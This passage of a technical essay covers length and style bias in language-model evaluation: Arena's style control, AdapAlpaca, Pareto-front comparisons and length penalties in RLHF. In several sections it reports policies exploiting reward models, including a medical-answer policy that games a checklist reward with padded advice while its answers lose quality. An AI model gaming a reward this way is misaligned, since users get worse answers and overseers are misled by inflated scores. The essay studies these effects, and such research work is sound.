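Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' scores with style held fixed, each $z_j$ is a difference in style and $\gamma_j$ is its effect on votes. The first version used four features: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Dividing the difference in length by the total length makes a gap of 20 tokens count for more between short answers. The result is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. Arena estimates one length effect for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates one for each model.

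Length had the largest effect of the four features. With style held fixed, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Arena later tested adding controls for the number of emojis and how positive or negative the text sounds.

Arena still uses style control, although the details have changed. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboards, includes the extension of the Bradley-Terry model that Arena uses for style control. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena added two corrections in May 2026 for votes collected during ordinary chats. One removes an advantage for the answer on the left, and the other removes an advantage for models from the same company as the model that wrote the previous turns. The search leaderboard has used the ordinary formula, without style control,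 by default since August 2025 because style affects votes differently there, which suggests that style control was the default elsewhere. Outsiders can inspect the code, but they can't fully recompute the live rankings because Arena promises to release only a fraction of the data (*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes similar adjustments for a rival leaderboard, with controls for response length, formatting and loading time. Loading time is included because users may also prefer the answer that arrives sooner.

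In 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives new models a provisional score before enough people have voted. Arena trains a reward model on millions of votes, uses its predictions in place of new votes, and then applies its usual ranking method. The resulting ranks have a correlation above 0.98 with ranks from live votes. This is strong evidence that the reward model predicts people's votes, but it doesn't show whether those votes overrate long answers. If they do, a reward model that predicts them perfectly will have the same bias. Style control can correct for this only if the ranking step includes it and its length coefficient is appropriate for both the predicted votes and people's votes.

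### Matching the answers themselves

AdapAlpaca, a variant of AlpacaEval by Hu and colleagues, changes the reference answers instead of adjusting the win rate afterwards. For each instruction there are reference answers in several length ranges, and the judge compares a model's answer with the reference from the same range. If $k(i)$ is the range that contains the answer $y_i$, and $b_{i,k(i)}$ is the reference answer in that range, the win rate is

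$$\frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P\big(y_i\text{ preferred to }b_{i,k(i)}\mid x_i\big).$$

Comparing answers of similar length avoids any assumption about the shape of the length effect. In Hu and colleagues' theory, it roughly equalises how much information the answers have room for, so the result depends more on whether the answer is correct, relevant and consistent.

When each response is compared with a reference answer in the same length range, a model that writes 150 words is judged against short answers and one that writes 700 against long ones. If the long reference answers need padding to reach 700 words, the wordier model has weaker answers to beat, and the two models' win rates are not quite comparable. A model could also still gain a little by writing to the upper end of a length range.

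Tasks with checkable answers can be scored without a judge. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), the company DatologyAI compares vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 20 benchmarks. It trained pairs of same-size models, one on a standard dataset and the other on a version selected for concise, correct answers. The models trained on the selected data were 12 to 14 percentage points more accurate and wrote less. In a regression that held length fixed, their lead was 17.55 points. Holding length fixed can therefore increase a better model's measured advantage when that model also writes less.

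Another pair of models could not be fairly matched on length. DatologyAI's four-billion-parameter model averaged about 30 tokens per answer, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, which writes out its reasoning, averaged 1,284. Their length distributions overlapped by 2.2%. DatologyAI treats the Qwen model's accuracy as inseparable from its reasoning, which seems right, since a version that answered in 30 tokens would in effect be a different model.

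### Comparing whole curves

A single run of each method gives two points, which usually differ in both score and length. Training each method at several settings gives a curve instead. For each length $T$, researchers can take the best score among runs that write no more than that:

$$S^*(T)=\max\{S_j:\ \bar T_j\le T\},$$

where $S_j$ is the score of run $j$ and $\bar T_j$ its mean length. The runs that no other run beats on both counts form the Pareto front. *ODIN* (2024) uses such fronts to compare ways of preventing a policy from exploiting length, after a large search over training settings. Its own method trains separate outputs for quality and length and discards the length output before reinforcement learning. This achieved a higher front with PPO and with another algorithm, ReMax.

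An invented example illustrates why the whole curve matters:

| Mean length (tokens) | Win rate, method P | Win rate, method Q |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 52% | 55% |
| 220 | 58% | 59% |
| 300 | 60% | 59% |

Q is better at 150 or 220 tokens and reaches its best score with 80 fewer tokens, but a paper that reported only each method's best run would put P ahead, 60% to 59%. A front can also mislead if one method gets more runs, because the front keeps the luckiest result at each length. Giving every method the same number of runs and retesting the selected runs on new prompts would guard against this.

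In Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT experiments, rescaling the reward during PPO training produced answers that averaged 128 tokens instead of 230 and lowered the mean reward by 0.30. Simulated annotators still preferred these answers to those of standard PPO 49% of the time, so standard PPO's higher reward and extra 102 tokens made essentially no difference to their preferences.

Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, compare methods at about the same mean length. They first trained policies on a reward model's score alone, then trained others with three different ways of discouraging length. To measure how much of the gain survived, they used

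$$\text{gain retained}=\frac{S_m-S_{\text{base}}}{S_{\text{quality only}}-S_{\text{base}}},$$

where $S$ is the average score on three benchmarks. Their own method, QGLAS, gives a bonus for brevity only to responses that the reward already favours, so a short response that scored badly never benefits. The other two, GR³ and GRLC, adjust the reward itself. These are the results for a four-billion-parameter Qwen model:

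| Method | Average score | Mean length (tokens) | Gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.46 | 3,792 | 0% |
| Quality reward only | 32.04 | 4,207 | 100% |
| GR³ | 29.20 | 2,824 | 75.5% |
| GRLC | 29.14 | 2,877 | 74.9% |
| QGLAS | 32.28 | 2,845 | 102.0% |

The QGLAS policy wrote less than the untrained base model and kept the whole gain, so the gain did not require extra length. On a larger model, GLM-4.7-Flash, QGLAS kept 98.4% of the gain, while the other two methods kept about 70%.

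The Qwen result has two limitations. Creative writing accounts for about nine tenths of the average gain, while the score for following precise instructions fell. The token counts also include the model's private reasoning, so final answers may still differ in length when the totals are equal.

Researchers can instead compare methods at equal KL divergence, plotting reward or judged quality against distance from the reference model. This shows how much a method gains for a given amount of change, but it does not hold length fixed. A policy that writes 60 tokens at 0.2 nats per token and one that writes 240 tokens at 0.05 nats per token have both moved 12 nats. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that PPO uses far more divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so equal-KL comparisons work best between variants of one algorithm. For claims about length, researchers need a second plot with length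 on the horizontal axis.

### Cases in which length explains little

Recent studies often report a length-controlled score beside the raw one. Yin, Fu and colleagues reported both for four-billion-parameter policies they trained either with a verifier on maths problems or with a reward model on chat prompts. The reward-model policy wrote longer answers on AlpacaEval, so length is an obvious possible confound.

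| Arena-Hard win rate | Verifier, maths prompts | Reward model, chat prompts | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 64.2% | 79.4% | 15.2 |
| With style control | 62.8% | 77.0% | 14.2 |

Style control removed only one point of the gap, so about 93% of it remained. That figure is a share of the gap in win rate between two trained policies, as judged by a separate language model. Singhal and colleagues' 2% on WebGPT is a share of the gain in reward between a model and its trained version. Because the two figures measure different things, the difference between them doesn't establish that newer reward models are less biased.

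A drop in quality can also have a cause other than length. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies policies trained to answer medical questions, with a reward that sums points for checklist items. Training raised a four-billion-parameter model's checklist score from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate physician-written criteria, which measure whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers had become four times as long. One response to "My baby has a fever" ran to more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

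Cutting the answers by 42% did not change the physicians' score, although verbosity had seemed the likely cause of the loss. A stronger KL penalty restored the score only when the policy had stopped learning. Changing how the reward combined the items helped more. The policy recovered about a third of the loss when related items counted only if the answer met all of them, even though the wording of the items stayed the same. Under the original reward, a policy could make up for a missing emergency referral with easy, unneeded advice. An evaluation that adjusted only for length would not have revealed this problem.

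### Adjusting for fluency

The adjustments on the leaderboards above cover length, formatting, emojis, sentiment, position and loading time. Fluency is not among them, though nothing in the mathematics rules it out. Dubois and colleagues note that their regression can handle other biases as additional features. With $\Delta F$ for the difference in fluency between two answers and $\Delta L$ for the transformed difference in length, the model would be

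$$\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\,\Delta L+\omega\,\Delta F\big),$$

and setting both differences to zero would estimate the result for equally long and equally fluent answers.

Measuring $F$ is the hard part. Perplexity would be a poor choice because it depends on length, which entangles the two terms. Garbled text also raises perplexity while repetitive text lowers it, so a single coefficient could not correct for both. A better measure would be ratings of equal-length excerpts, made by people or by a language model whose ratings have been checked against people's.

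Unlike token counts, fluency ratings contain errors. In a linear regression, random error in a feature shrinks its estimated effect. If only 60% of the variation in fluency ratings within each method is real and the rest is noise, the regression removes only about 60% of the effect of fluency. Part of an adjusted gain could then still come from fluency, even though the results table presents the gain as adjusted for it. Researchers would have to rate some answers several times to estimate the noise and correct for it.

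They would also need answers that differ in fluency but not in content, or the coefficient would also reflect other faults of bad writing. They could create these by editing answers to add or remove errors, and then score both versions.

It isn't clear that evaluators should adjust scores for fluency. Most people would count fluency as part of a good answer, so removing its effect would mean not penalizing a policy for writing badly. For judging overall quality, it makes more sense to report fluency separately. The adjustment is useful for narrower questions, such as whether a reward model scored one policy higher because of its content or its style.

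### Does holding length fixed remove useful detail?

The main objection to all these methods is that good answers are sometimes longer because they contain more. Suppose training teaches a policy to check its arithmetic, which takes 60 tokens and catches enough mistakes to raise the reward by 0.5. If the reward rises only on the prompts where the policy adds the check, a regression that controls for length will estimate a gain of zero at fixed length. In causal terms, length is a mediator here, so adjusting for it removes the improvement that came from the added check.

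Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge that their analysis is observational and that a written-out chain of reasoning could increase both length and quality. They propose randomised trials as a remedy. DatologyAI's results give the second concern some support. Ordinary wordiness did not improve accuracy in any of its comparisons, but longer answers that contained reasoning beat those of its concise models in four of eight groups of skills at two billion parameters, and in one of eight at four billion.

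Controlling for length brought AlpacaEval closer to human votes on Arena. If the adjustment had mostly removed detail that people value, agreement should have fallen. The closer agreement suggests that the GPT-4 judge gave length more weight than people do, but it doesn't establish how much weight people ought to give it, because Arena's voters may also overrate long answers.

The raw and adjusted gains together give a range for the true gain in quality. Let $u$ be the value of the useful content that usually comes with an extra token, and $\lambda$ the undeserved bonus for the token itself. If answers grow by $\Delta T$ tokens, an adjustment that works perfectly removes $(u+\lambda)\,\Delta T$ from the gain, although only $\lambda\,\Delta T$ is undeserved. The true gain therefore lies between the adjusted and raw figures, provided that answers have become longer and neither $u$ nor $\lambda$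 is negative. For methods A and B in the invented regression, the range is 0.04 to 0.6.

The range is wide, and it fails when the reward model penalises verbosity, because $\lambda$ is then negative and the true gain can be larger than the raw one. It is therefore worth first testing the sign of the length bias with pairs of answers that differ only in padding.

Researchers can narrow the range of possible gains by examining the added text. They could remove it from a random sample of answers, smooth over the cuts, and ask people who don't know the purpose of the test which version is more useful. If readers find the shortened answers at least as useful, the true gain is close to the adjusted figure. For questions with checkable answers, researchers could limit the length of the trained policy's responses and check whether its accuracy falls.

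*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* proposes changing the task instead, by stating a length limit in the instruction. For many requests, the right length for an answer is ambiguous, so neither the raw nor the adjusted win rate has a clear standard. A stated limit removes this ambiguity. The policy must select which details to include, and a judge can compare answers written under the same limit. However, this test no longer measures whether a policy can choose a sensible length on its own.
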